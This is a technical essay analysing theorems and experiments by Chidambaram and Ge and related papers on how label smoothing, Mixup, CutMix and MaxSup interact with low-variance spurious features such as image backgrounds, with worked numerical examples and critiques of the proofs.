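Practitioners usually combine label smoothing with weight decay, and neither theorem covers that combination. Theorem 3.6 has smoothed labels without weight decay, and Theorem 3.3 has weight decay without smoothed labels. The approximation from the worked example can include both. For features with independent noise, the weights become proportional to μ/(κs + β), and each feature's contribution to the average margin becomes proportional to

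μ² / (κs + β)

Setting β = 0 gives the earlier result. When β is much larger than κs for every feature, the variances no longer matter and the model favours the feature with the larger mean.

If the background is constant at 0.1 and the object is unchanged, a background-only model needs a weight of 29.4 to reach the target. Its margins have no spread, so the only addition to the unavoidable loss at the target is the weight-decay penalty of (β/2)·29.4², or about 433β. An object-only model needs a weight of 1.47, which reduces the penalty to about 1.1β, but the spread of its margins adds another 0.017 to the loss. The background-only model therefore has the lower total loss when β is below about 0.00004, and the object-only model does when β is above that value.

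The best model uses both features, but the balance shifts at the same point:

| Weight decay β | Object's share of the average margin | Accuracy with a reversed background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.00004 | 50% | about 50% |
| 0.0001 | 72% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 92% | 100% |

A weight decay of 0.0005 is common, and Chidambaram and Ge use it as their standard setting for this kind of two-feature data. In this example, it is more than enough to keep the smoothed model from relying mainly on the background. But the threshold depends on the features. If the constant background has a value of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the model starts to favour the object only at a weight decay of about 0.001, and at 0.0005 the background still provides two thirds of the margin. If the background is as strong as the object, no amount of weight decay makes the object contribute more than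 the background.

With weight decay, the strength of smoothing also matters. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.75, the largest value that Chidambaram and Ge tried in their ten-coordinate test, raises κ from 0.0475 to 0.234. This makes the penalty on spread about five times as large, so it takes about five times as much weight decay to reverse the preference.

### Do trained models reach these solutions?

The theorems describe the weights that minimise the loss, but training may stop long before a model reaches them. Chidambaram and Ge trained logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers, with weight decay, label smoothing or Mixup on 500 points from their two-coordinate example. One coordinate varies between 1 and 10, and the other is always 0.1. The decision boundaries of the label-smoothing and Mixup models depended more on the constant coordinate than the weight-decay boundary did, especially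 at extreme settings. None of the models relied on that coordinate alone, which Chidambaram and Ge attribute to the finite sample and the limited training time.

Training time is a much more likely explanation for the smoothed models. The constant coordinate has no variance in a sample of 500 points either, so the exact minimiser on that sample also ignores the other coordinate. With α = 0.1, that minimiser has a weight of 29.4 on the constant coordinate. The models were trained for 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The slope of the smoothed loss is never steeper than 0.95, and the coordinate's value is only 0.1, so plain gradient descent can change its weight by less than 0.001 per step and less than 0.5 in total. If each class has its own weight vector, the limit is still below 1. The experiment shows a tendency in the predicted direction, but the models were far from the solution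 that the theorem describes.

A faint background may therefore do less harm in practice than the theorem implies, because a model takes so long to learn it. Beck and colleagues found a similar delay in simulations with one perfectly constant feature. When the penalty on the logits was weak, the model first fitted the training data using the noise and only much later switched to the constant feature. The delay grew without limit as the penalty approached zero.

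Chidambaram and Ge also tested 5,000 points with ten coordinates each. Five coordinates were always 0.1, and the other five were spread evenly from 1 to 100. After training, the length of the weight vector on the five high-variance coordinates was effectively zero for smoothed models, except at or very near α = 0. With weight decay alone, the length stayed clearly above zero, even at the strongest setting.

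This is what the theorems predict, but the length of the weight vector is a poor measure of reliance. The high-variance coordinates average 50.5, so a smoothed model with α = 0.1 could reach its target using only those five, with weights of about 0.012 each. That weight vector would have length 0.026, which also looks like zero. A model trained on ordinary labels has no target, so its margins can grow much larger, which requires larger weights even if it relies on the same features. The share of the average margin that comes from the high-variance coordinates would have been a better measure, because it does not depend on the scale of the features or the size of the margins.

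## What mixing the inputs adds

Label smoothing sets the same target for every training example, while Mixup sets a different one for each blend of two images. Chidambaram and Ge prove that linear models trained with Mixup still favour the low-variance feature. This seems to conflict with two earlier papers, which proved that Mixup helps networks learn features that ERM misses.

### A different target for every blend

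Suppose a linear model gives every cow photograph a logit of m and every horse photograph a logit of −m. A blend of the two with weight λ on the cow then has the logit

λ·m + (1 − λ)·(−m) = (2λ − 1)·m

The label gives "cow" a probability of λ, so the logit that matches it is log(λ/(1 − λ)). The model's logit changes linearly with λ but the matching logit doesn't, so no single value of m fits every blend. For same-class pairs, such as two cows, the loss keeps falling as m grows because their label stays at 100%.

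Training has to settle on a compromise. With equal numbers of cows and horses, and every λ equally likely, the loss is lowest when m is about 3.54:

| Blend | Label for "cow" | Matching logit | m that would give it | Prediction at m = 3.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% cow, 40% horse | 60% | 0.41 | 2.03 | 67% |
| 70% cow, 30% horse | 70% | 0.85 | 2.12 | 80% |
| 90% cow, 10% horse | 90% | 2.20 | 2.75 | 94% |
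| 99% cow, 1% horse | 99% | 4.60 | 4.69 | 97% |
| Two cows | 100% | infinite | infinite | 97% |

Most of the predictions for cow-and-horse blends are too confident, because the same-class pairs pull m upwards.

### What Theorem 3.7 claims and how the proof works

Theorem 3.7 gives Mixup the same bound that Theorem 3.6 gives label smoothing, under the same assumption, so the object's weight should shrink to zero as the background's variance does. The theorem allows any symmetric distribution of λ except one where λ is always 0 or always 1. As worded, this includes a λ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is ordinary ERM. The theorem also needs a condition that the paper states elsewhere, which excludes distributions that coincide with ERM.

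The proof starts by fixing λ and the classes of the two images. The loss is then convex in the blend's logit, so Jensen's inequality again adds a cost for variance. Removing that cost leaves the loss at the average logit for each λ and pair of classes. Chidambaram and Ge could write down the margin that minimises this remaining loss for label smoothing, but for Mixup they only show that some solution with no weight on the object minimises it. Every component of the gradient is positive when the background weights are very large and negative when those weights are very negative, so they conclude that the gradient must be zero somewhere in between.

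With several background coordinates, this conclusion needs another step, because the components could reach zero at different places. A shorter argument avoids this problem by using the fact that the features average zero over the whole dataset, so the two class averages lie on one line through zero. The remaining loss therefore depends on the weights only through the average margin, and any background weights that produce the best average margin are enough to minimize it. In the example above, that margin is 3.54.

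The rest of the proof repeats the one for label smoothing and has the same gaps. It supports only the slower square-root rate, and it omits the covariance between object and background. The counterexample to Theorem 3.6, which uses a faint copy of the object's noise, also applies to Theorem 3.7, because a model that gives every example the same margin is optimal under Mixup too.

The proof also wrongly assumes that the loss grows without limit as the weights grow when λ is always ½, a case the theorem includes. If the background is constant, a background-only model with any weights gives a half-and-half blend of a cow and a horse a logit of zero, which is correct for that blend. Same-class pairs always favour larger weights, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Training still favours the background, however. Any fixed weight on the object gives the half-and-half blends unequal logits,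 so the loss can approach its lowest value only if the object's weight goes to zero.

How strongly does Mixup penalise variance? Averaging two images reduces it. If the logits of unmixed images have a variance of v within each class, the logits of a blend have a variance of

(λ² + (1 − λ)²)·v

which is between half of v and all of v. On the other hand, cow-and-horse blends have logits closer to zero, where the loss curves most. With every λ equally likely, the two effects nearly cancel out. For small v, the extra loss is about 0.024·v, practically the same as for label smoothing with α = 0.1. When the noise in the features is independent, their weights are again roughly proportional to μ/s, and about the same amount of weight decay would reverse the preference.

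Chidambaram and Ge mention two earlier studies in which ERM and Mixup can learn the same classifier from Gaussian data. They note that their theory, which requires bounded inputs, does not cover those cases. The overlap between Gaussian classes explains the agreement better. Because the classes overlap, ERM has a finite minimiser even without weight decay, and if they share a covariance matrix, its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, as they are under Mixup. ERM therefore already favours low-variance features on such data, and adding Mixup does not change the classifier.

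### Why a fixed background predicts the mixed label

Intuitively, a fixed background shows how much of each image went into a blend (λ), though Chidambaram and Ge do not give this explanation. If every cow stands on the same green and every horse on the same brown, the shade of the blended background determines λ exactly. The overlaid animals determine it only roughly, because a large, faint cow can resemble a small, clear one.

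For example, suppose the background is 0.1 for cows and −0.1 for horses. When a cow and a horse are mixed, a blended background of 0.04 can only come from λ = 0.7. Suppose also that the object ranges from 1 to 3 for cows and from −3 to −1 for horses. A blended object value of 0.5 can then come from any λ between 0.375 and 0.875. The background therefore predicts the mixed label much better, even though the object alone could classify every unmixed photograph.

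A linear model can only partly exploit this, as the table shows. A network that can compute a curved function of the colour could match the labels of all the blends. Two cow backgrounds blend into pure green, which correctly indicates 100% cow.

This intuition is about which feature Mixup favours, but it doesn't explain why Mixup improves accuracy. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and drew the mixing weight for the labels independently of the one for the images. Accuracy improved about as much as with ordinary Mixup. In that version, the shade of a blended background does not determine the exact label weights. It still shows which image dominates, so the best prediction is the average label, which gives 75% to the dominant image's class. This resembles strong label smoothing,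 so it should still penalise variance.

### Two features that trade off

*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where λ is always ½. In the simplest version of its data, each class has two features of its own. Every image contains a share t of one feature and 1 − t of the other, with t spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. For cows, the features might be the head and the body, with photographs that show more of one showing less of the other.

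Take a model with a weight of 20 on the head and none on the body. Its "cow" logit is 20t, which ranges from 2 to 18. A model with a weight of 10 on each feature has the logit

10·t + 10·(1 − t) = 10

for every cow. ERM can accept either model, since both classify all the images correctly and both can lower the loss further by increasing their weights.

Midpoint Mixup penalises the one-feature model heavily. Suppose the model treats horses the same way, and a half-and-half blend combines a cow with t = 0.8 and a horse with t = 0.3. The logits are 8 for "cow" and 3 for "horse", so the model predicts cow with a probability of 99.3% although the label is 50%, and the loss is 2.51. The two-feature model has a logit of 5 for each class, so it predicts 50% and its loss is 0.69, the lowest possible. Larger weights increase the one-feature model's error but don't change the two-feature model's prediction.

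Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with very high probability over the training data, a linear model can approach the lowest possible Midpoint Mixup loss only if it weights both features equally. For other distributions of the mixing weight λ, a model with equal weights cannot reach the lowest loss available to an unrestricted model, because its outputs are constant and cannot match every mixed label. The researchers still expect the best model of a given type to use both features almost equally.

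ERM's failure does not arise in this linear version because, as Chidambaram and colleagues note, gradient descent on a linear model would not normally leave one feature unlearned. Their main theorems therefore concern a two-layer network and images made of many patches. A few patches contain the class's own two features, with strengths that add up to a constant, and the others contain faint features of other classes. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies an image correctly with the other feature set to zero.

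For a large number of classes and enough data, the theorems say that with high probability:

- ERM classifies all the training images correctly but learns exactly one feature for nearly every class (Theorem 4.6).
- Midpoint Mixup also classifies them all correctly and learns both features for every class (Theorem 4.7).

ERM and Midpoint Mixup differ in what happens after the network has learned one feature. With its random starting weights, the network responds slightly more to one of the two features, and its activation function amplifies the gap. Under ERM, the network soon fits the training images using the stronger feature, so the gradients shrink and the weaker feature never catches up. Under Midpoint Mixup, a large gap between the features produces errors on the blended images, and correcting those errors strengthens the network's response to the weaker feature.

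Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that Midpoint Mixup's advantage matters when one feature is spurious and disappears at test time. ERM may have learned only that feature, while Midpoint Mixup will probably have learned the real one too. The theorems do not show that Mixup improves test accuracy on images like those in training, since one feature is enough to classify them. Theorem 3.7 also makes it hard to treat this advantage as a general reason to use Mixup against spurious features.

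### Adding features to reduce variance

Chidambaram and Ge reconcile the two results by saying that Mixup learns several features when this lowers the variance of the model's output. The trade-off data fit this explanation well. With weights a and b on the two features, the variance of the logit is

0.053·(a − b)²

so only equal weights remove it. Each feature varies a lot within its class, but their sum never does. The pair of background pixels that an animal covers by turns works in the same way.

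The result depends on the trade-off, and a small change to the data reverses it. Suppose the first feature always has a strength of ½ and only the second varies. A model that uses only the first feature then has a constant output, and any weight on the second adds variance. The loss that previously required both features now favours dropping the second. If the constant feature is a spurious background, Midpoint Mixup does not prevent the model from relying on it. The image experiments in which Midpoint Mixup outperformed ERM used training data with the trade-off built in.

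The explanation can also be made precise for any background and object. Start with a model that uses only the background, and move a little weight to the object while keeping the average margin the same. The variance of the margins falls if

covariance of object and background < s_L·(μ_H/μ_L)

where s_L is the variance of the background, and μ_L and μ_H are the averages of the background and the object, both positive. If the background is constant, both sides are zero and the object cannot help. If the background varies even slightly and the object varies independently, some weight on the object always helps, but possibly very little. In the earlier worked example, the best amount was 4% of the background's contribution. If the two vary in opposite directions, the object helps more, and in the trade-off data it helps as much as the first feature does.

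The comparison is imperfect because the papers study different models. Chidambaram and Ge cover any symmetric distribution of λ and compare Mixup with ERM plus weight decay, but only for linear models at the minimum of the loss. The 2023 theorems describe gradient descent in a nonlinear network, fix λ in advance and compare Mixup with ERM without weight decay. Variance explains why the best solutions differ between the two kinds of data, but this doesn't prove that a network would ignore a variable object when the background is constant.

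### Common and rare features

Zou and colleagues considered features that differ in frequency. For example, most cows in a training set might be brown and a few black, and flipping or rotating the photographs would not turn a brown cow into a black one. In the researchers' data, each image contains either the common or the rare feature of its class, and its other patches contain random noise and faint copies of both classes' common features. The share of images with the rare feature shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of training images. If the constant is one, this share is 0.001 for n = 10,000, or about ten images.

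By Theorem 4.1, a two-layer network trained with ERM never properly learns the rare feature. It learns the common feature first, then fits the few remaining images by memorising their individual noise, which is faster than learning the rare feature they share. Once those images are fitted, the gradients shrink and learning stops. The memorised noise doesn't help on new images with the rare feature, so the prediction depends on the faint common features in them, and the network misclassifies about half of these images.

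With Mixup, the same network reaches nearly zero test error at some point during training (Theorem 4.2). Some mixed inputs have a common and a rare feature of the same class in the same patch, so when the network learns to respond more to the common feature, these inputs make it respond more to the rare one too. The proof uses a fixed λ between ½ and 1.

Chidambaram and Ge see no conflict here, because both features are fixed patterns with no variance and the high variance is in the noise. Each pattern does look the same wherever it appears, but whether it appears varies from cow to cow. If 10% of cows are black, the presence of the brown pattern (1 or 0) has a variance of 0.09 among cows, and so does the presence of the black one. Every cow has exactly one of the two, so their sum is always 1. The rare feature therefore lowers the output variance in the same way as the second feature in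 the trade-off data. This supports the reconciliation better than their reason does.

However, Zou and colleagues' proof does not rely on lower variance. It concerns the beginning of training, when all the network's outputs are still close to zero and differences between them hardly affect the loss. Removing the variance would require equally strong responses to both features, but the proof only guarantees a response to the rare feature that is weaker than the response to the common one, by a factor close to the rare feature's frequency. This weaker response is enough for their result because it only has to outweigh the faint copies of the common features.

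Their experiments also suggest that Mixup's benefits arise early in training. In a simulation with 300 examples, turning Mixup off halfway through strengthened the common feature without weakening the rare one. On CIFAR-10, without other augmentation or weight decay, a network trained with Mixup for only the first 125 of 200 iterations was substantially more accurate than one trained with Mixup throughout. Theorem 3.7 describes only the minimum of the Mixup loss, so it may explain little about where the method's benefits come from.

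Neither the common nor the rare feature in this data is spurious, and the rare feature competes only with noise that differs from image to image. A fixed background would compete much more strongly, because it appears in every image of its class and still predicts the label on new images from the same source. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) models Mixup as weakening an image's meaningful features while adding noisy ones, and concludes that training on such images helps a network capture class-specific features. This also leaves open whether Mixup helps a network learn spurious features, because a meadow that appears only behind cows is specific to its class too.

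### Pasting patches instead of averaging

CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image occupies. In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) compared it with ERM and with Cutout, which erases part of an image but leaves the label unchanged. Their data resemble those of Zou and colleagues, but with three levels of frequency and an especially strong patch of noise in each image.

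ERM learns only the common features. Cutout also learns the rare ones, because it sometimes erases the strong noise that the network would otherwise memorise. CutMix learns even the extremely rare ones. If common, rare and extremely rare features appeared in 80%, 15% and 5% of images, the theorems would give test accuracies of about 90% for ERM, 97.5% for Cutout and nearly 100% for CutMix. A simulation with those frequencies showed the same pattern in the features that each method learned.

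CutMix achieves this because, at the lowest possible loss, every patch of a training image contributes equally to the output, whether it contains a common feature, a rare one or noise. Equal contributions are best because the mixed label depends only on how many patches come from each image. If a composite has four patches from a cow photograph and four from a horse photograph, equal contributions cancel out and the prediction is 50%, which matches the label. If a model relies only on the cow's head, its prediction depends on whether the head is among the four cow patches.

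Oh and Yun did not include a spurious feature, but their argument suggests what CutMix would do with a fixed background. Suppose each cow photograph has eight patches, two showing the cow and six showing identical grass. A model that ignores the cow would misjudge composites in which the cow's patches count towards the label. If every patch contributes equally, the cow provides a quarter of the output and the grass three quarters. The cow therefore gets more weight than in Theorem 3.7, where a linear model trained with ordinary Mixup gives it almost none when the background is nearly constant. But if a cow appeared against the background used in the horse photographs, the six background patches would still outweigh the two showing the cow, and the model would answer "horse".

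Pasting therefore changes the prediction for a fixed background but does not remove the danger. A background often varies least, which averaging favours, and also covers the most area, which pasting favours. The estimate for CutMix also assumes that the network can make every animal patch contribute equally. In Oh and Yun's model, the network can do this on the training images partly by memorising noise, which they warn could reduce accuracy in practice. Patches from new animals would not contribute so evenly, so the cow's share of the output could be less reliable than the grass's.

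## How far the argument carries to neural networks

A linear model has one weight for each input coordinate, so the linear theorems can state how much it relies on the background. In a deep network, every pixel passes through many layers, and no single weight shows which part of the image matters. Chidambaram and Ge therefore prove a weaker result for networks, about the model's outputs.

### Excess loss and varying outputs

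For each of the K classes, take the variance of each output probability across the images of that class and add up these variances. V is the average of these sums, weighted by how common each class is. Proposition 3.9 states that for any model and any smoothing strength α above zero,

smoothed loss ≥ lowest possible loss + C·V

where C is a positive constant. Proposition 3.10 is the same bound for Mixup, with V measured among blends that share the same λ and the same two classes. Both proofs use Jensen's inequality again, because the loss curves upwards as a function of the predicted probabilities.

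The published version prints V incorrectly as Var(E[g(X) | Y = y]), the variance of each class's average output, where g(X) is the list of probabilities. The average output is fixed for each class, so this variance is zero, and the inequality reduces to the fact that no model does better than the best one. The 2024 preprint has Var(g(X) | Y = y), the variance of the outputs within each class. The proof supports that version, so the change looks like a mistake.

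### Different features can give the same outputs

Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every horse on sand. One network recognises the animals and another recognises the ground. If both give every training image exactly its smoothed label, both have V = 0 and the lowest possible loss. Their outputs differ only on images such as a cow on sand, and the propositions apply equally to both. Chidambaram and Ge say that showing what a network has learned would require analysing the training algorithm, and they call the lack of such an analysis their main theoretical limitation.

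A small example, which is not from their paper, shows that the linear conclusion can fail in a network. In the earlier worked example, the object had a value x between 1 and 3 for cows and between −3 and −1 for horses. A linear model passes this variation on to its output. A network can use two ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, to compute

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

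This is exactly 1 for every cow and −1 for every horse. The object feature now has no within-class variance, so a model that uses it alone can reach the lowest smoothed loss. The network could remove the small variation in the background in the same way, so the smoothed loss no longer favours either feature. Weight decay would probably favour the object, because the background's signal is only a tenth as strong.

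Any remaining preference for the background has to come from the course of training or from limits on the network. The background is nearly constant from the start, whereas the network first has to learn to make the object constant. Chidambaram and Ge make the related point that constant outputs may require very large weights, so they may no longer be optimal when large weights are penalized.

Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, is more optimistic about backgrounds. An information bottleneck keeps the information needed to predict the label and discards as much other information about the input as possible. Kudo proves that label smoothing can find optimal solutions to this trade-off, and reports experiments in which it made models less sensitive to redundant factors. A background is redundant if it adds no information about the label once the animal's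 shape is known. But if the background also predicts every training label, the shape is redundant too once the background is known. Compression then favours discarding one of them, but not necessarily the background.

### When classes overlap

The propositions need an assumption that Chidambaram and Ge do not state. In an example that is also not in their paper, a ten-class problem has α = 0.1, and half of the cow photographs and half of the horse photographs are too blurred for anyone to tell the two animals apart. The best possible model gives "cow" a probability of 0.91 on a sharp cow photograph, and gives "cow" and "horse" 0.46 each on a blurred one.

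The model's outputs therefore vary among the cows, with a variance of 0.051 for the "cow" probability and the same for the "horse" probability, or about 0.10 in total. Yet its excess loss is zero, because no model has a lower loss. Proposition 3.9 would require the excess loss to be at least C times a positive number.

Kudo states the missing assumption that the same input never has two different labels. According to Kudo, benchmark datasets generally satisfy this assumption, but without it label smoothing is not necessarily an optimal information bottleneck. The requirement for Mixup is stricter because the blended image must determine the mixed label.

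The bound also holds if we replace "lowest possible loss" with the loss of a model that matches every label exactly, which is 0.50 here. The best model's average loss on cows and horses is 0.79, so its excess becomes 0.29, which satisfies the inequality. However, much of that excess is then unavoidable. Less variance is also not always better, because a model with constant outputs within each class would have to treat all cows and horses alike, which would raise its loss to 1.08.

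### Ordinary labels also limit output variance

Even when the input determines the label, the propositions do not show a difference between training with softened labels and training with ordinary ones. The following calculation, which is also not from the paper, gives nearly the same bound for plain cross-entropy.

Let p be the probability that the model gives the true class. The ordinary loss is −log p, which is always at least (1 − p)². The other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the sum of their squares is at most (1 − p)². The squared distance between the output and the ordinary label is therefore at most 2(1 − p)², and so at most twice the loss. Variance never exceeds the average squared distance from a fixed point, which gives

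V ≤ 2 × ordinary loss

If ERM reduces the training loss to 0.01, V is at most 0.02. Pinsker's inequality removes the factor of two from this bound. It also implies Proposition 3.9 with C = 1 for any α when the input determines the label. Fitting the training data well therefore leads to low output variance, with or without softened labels.

The difference must lie in the logits, where only softened labels set a finite target, as in the linear case. Suppose a two-class model gives one cow photograph a margin of 10 and another a margin of 20. The variance of these margins is 25, but V is about a billionth. The average ordinary loss is 0.00002, while the smoothed losses with α = 0.1 are 0.50 for the first photograph and 1.00 for the second.

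Weight decay complicates this contrast, because it also keeps the logits finite. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, studied a simplified network in which the last-layer features, the numbers that the final linear layer receives, are free variables. Training can choose them separately for each image, subject to a penalty on their size and on the size of the final weights. With balanced classes and at least as many features as classes, their solution implies that the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by

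log(K/(c + α) − K + 1)

where c grows with the two penalties. This holds as long as c + α is below one.

The penalties and the smoothing enter this formula only as a sum. With ten classes, α = 0.05 without a penalty gives a gap of 5.25, and so does c = 0.05 without smoothing. In both cases, the best outputs are constant within each class. The difference between smoothing and weight decay in the linear theorems therefore depends on how hard it is for the model to make its features constant. In this simplified network, doing so is equally easy for every image, because the features do not have to be computed from pixels. For the same reason, the formula cannot show whether a real network would use the animal or the grass.

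### The ResNet-18 measurements

Chidambaram and Ge also trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using weight decay alone, weight decay with label smoothing, or weight decay with Mixup. They then measured the variance of the last-layer features, or activations, and of the output probabilities. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Dataset | Added to weight decay | Test error (%) | Activation variance | Output variance |
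|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 8.40 ± 0.58 | 198 ± 5 | 0.133 ± 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing | 7.96 ± 0.30 | 33.0 ± 5.9 | 0.099 ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 5.90 ± 0.21 | 18.4 ± 0.4 | 0.059 ± 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100 | Nothing | 31.59 ± 0.36 | 673 ± 23 | 0.406 ± 0.007 |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing | 28.55 ± 4.7 | 54.7 ± 5.6 | 0.188 ± 0.027 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 26.83 ± 0.44 | 82.2 ± 1.2 | 0.143 ± 0.004 |

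Both kinds of variance and the average error fell in every comparison, although the drop in error from label smoothing on CIFAR-100 is smaller than its standard deviation. Chidambaram and Ge claim only a correlation between lower variance and lower error. That caution is justified, because on CIFAR-100 label smoothing produced a lower activation variance than Mixup but a higher average error.

The results are less consistent for deeper networks. Chidambaram and Ge repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, using a batch size of 512 because of memory limits. Output variance fell in every case. Activation variance also fell on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it fluctuated greatly, even late in training. For ResNet-101 it averaged 491 with weight decay alone, 2,280 with label smoothing and 1,701 with Mixup, which reverses the ResNet-18 result. The standard deviations for label smoothing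 and Mixup were nearly as large as the averages. Chidambaram and Ge suspect that the smaller batches contributed, but they did not investigate further.

Fewer mistakes could explain part of the fall in output variance, because a network that misclassifies some cows gives them different outputs from the rest. Chidambaram and Ge reply that ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 made slightly more mistakes with label smoothing (6.90% against 6.87%), yet its output variance fell from 0.110 to 0.088. This rules out fewer mistakes as the cause in that case, but smoothing also compresses the range of the outputs, which is a simpler explanation than tighter clusters. At α = 0.1, a network with the same underlying probability estimates would output 0.9p + 0.01 instead of p, which multiplies the variance by 0.81 and would alone reduce it from 0.110 to 0.089.

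The same factor explains most of the fall for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100. There it would reduce the value from 0.406 to only 0.33, whereas the measured value was 0.188.

They also point out that the true class's probability accounts for only part of the output variance, for example 0.066 of 0.133 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay alone. This is weak evidence against mistakes as the explanation, because mistakes would produce about the same share. When the true class loses probability, other classes gain it, so their probabilities vary too.

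No spurious feature was added to these images, so the experiments measure clustering and accuracy, not reliance on shortcuts. A separate experiment, with a two-layer network on coloured MNIST, comes closest to testing a nonlinear network on images with a spurious background.

### Neural collapse

Another weakness of activation variance is that it depends on scale. Doubling all the last-layer features and halving the weights that follow leaves the outputs unchanged but quadruples the variance. Guo and colleagues found that label smoothing makes both the features and the final weights much smaller. The sixfold fall in activation variance on CIFAR-10 could therefore partly reflect smaller features.

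Research on neural collapse offers a better measure. Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears when training continues long after a network fits its training data. Three things happen:

- The features of each image move towards the average for its class.
- The class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart.
- The final layer's weights line up with those averages.

Guo and colleagues measure the first of these by comparing the variance within classes with the variance between them, which removes the dependence on scale. For one feature and two balanced classes, their measure is s/(2μ²), half the inverse of the ratio μ²/s used for input features.

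The networks were ResNets trained on three sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10) for 800 passes, with weight decay but no data augmentation. They collapsed both with and without label smoothing, but label smoothing with α = 0.05 made them collapse faster and further. Very small and very large values of α produced less collapse, though the results changed little between 0.02 and 0.8. These results are better evidence that label smoothing produces tight clusters than the raw activation variances are.

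Tight clusters can also make a network more confident in its mistakes. When it misclassifies a horse as a cow, the horse's features may lie close to the cow average, which makes the network confident in the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues use this to explain label smoothing's mixed effect on calibration. Before temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number chosen after training, label smoothing reduced the calibration error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but increased it on STL-10. After temperature scaling, label smoothing increased the error on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, the error after scaling was 6.5% with label smoothing and 5.6% with ordinary labels.

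Neither low output variance nor collapse shows whether a network recognises the cow or the grass. In both cases the network discards differences that it does not need to predict the training labels, and those differences may matter for another task.

### The cost to transfer, and MaxSup

Zhou and colleagues measured this loss by freezing ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and fitting a new linear classifier to their last-layer features on other datasets. Label smoothing had improved ImageNet accuracy, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 74.6%. When they searched a wider range of settings for the new classifier, the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank to 1.6 points. The drop remained larger on tasks with finer distinctions, from 70.2% to 64.5% on bird species and from 91.0% to 84.8% on flowers.

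Zhou and colleagues blame the tight clusters on the same part of the smoothed loss as the confident mistakes. For any number of classes, the penalty that smoothing adds is

α × (true class's logit − average logit)

The harmful part is the push on the true class's logit when another logit is already higher. Their remedy, MaxSup, penalises the highest logit instead:

α × (highest logit − average logit)

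On ImageNet, DeiT-Small reached 75.91% accuracy with label smoothing and 76.12% with MaxSup. Removing only the harmful part of the smoothing penalty gave 75.98%, so that part lowers accuracy only slightly. MaxSup also recovered much of the transfer accuracy lost with label smoothing. In the wider search, it reached 67.3% on birds and 88.8% on flowers, better than label smoothing but still below ordinary training.

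Whether it does so by loosening the clusters is less clear. In the ResNet-50 networks, the average distance between validation images of the same class was 0.331 with ordinary labels, 0.254 with label smoothing and 0.300 with MaxSup. But MaxSup also moved different classes further apart. With label smoothing, the within-class distance was 54% of the average distance between all images. With MaxSup it was 50%, so its clusters were relatively tighter. Another method, which penalises the size of all logits, kept a within-class distance of 0.314 but transferred worse to CIFAR-10 than label smoothing did, so within-class distance alone does not explain transfer.

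MaxSup also leaves the preference for a low-variance background intact in at least one important case. Zhou and colleagues note that it is equivalent to label smoothing whenever the model's prediction is correct. When the prediction is wrong, the MaxSup loss is higher than the label smoothing loss, because the highest logit exceeds the true class's. So if the model with the lowest smoothed loss classifies every training example correctly, it also minimises the MaxSup loss. The earlier linear example with a faint background meets this condition. Training with MaxSup could produce the same weights there, and the model would still misclassify every animal once the backgrounds were swapped.

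Label smoothing and MaxSup can differ when a model makes mistakes during training, as models on ImageNet do. Zhou and colleagues present heatmaps that highlight a pole near a bird or tubes near a goldfish when DeiT-Small is trained with label smoothing, and highlight the animal more when it is trained with MaxSup. These are selected images, and a heatmap does not show how the prediction would change on a different background.

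## What the synthetic datasets test

The images used in the ResNet measurements contained no known shortcut, so the measurements could not show reliance on one. Chidambaram and Ge therefore also trained models on data with an added spurious feature, then tested them on data where that feature no longer predicted the class. The feature was a single pixel in small photographs, the background colour of handwritten digits or, in a February 2024 preprint, extra image channels. In a similar 2023 experiment with extra channels, Chidambaram and colleagues had found that Mixup did better than ordinary training.

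### One pixel that reveals the class

The simplest test uses two classes from CIFAR-10, aeroplanes (−1) and cars (+1), with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. A smaller version uses apples (−1) and aquarium fish (+1) from CIFAR-100, with 1,000 training images and 200 test images. The steps are:

1. Shift and scale each colour channel so that it has mean zero and variance one in the training data, and apply the same transformation to the test data.
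2. In every training image, replace the red value of the top-left pixel with 0.1 times the label, which gives 0.1 for cars and −0.1 for planes.
3. Leave the test images unchanged.
4. Train a logistic regression model for 100 passes over the data, in batches of 500, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005.

Chidambaram and Ge trained five models at each of 20 evenly spaced settings per method: weight decay from 0 to 0.1, label smoothing from 0 to 0.75, and Mixup with α from 0 to 8. Test error was high at every setting of label smoothing and Mixup, but much lower at every weight decay setting above zero. The results were noisier on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images.

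They also divided the size of the pixel's weight by the length of the weight vector on the other 3,071 values. They take this ratio to confirm that the smoothed and Mixup models had learned to use the pixel. But a large ratio does not show that the pixel provides most of the training margin, because the pixel is so faint that it needs about ten times as much weight as an ordinary value to change a training prediction by the same amount.

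The pixel is an ideal low-variance feature for the theory. It has no within-class variance, always has the correct sign, and is so weak that a model using it alone needs a weight of 29.4 to reach the smoothing target at α = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, which has more training images than values per image, the exact minimiser of the smoothed loss should use only this pixel.

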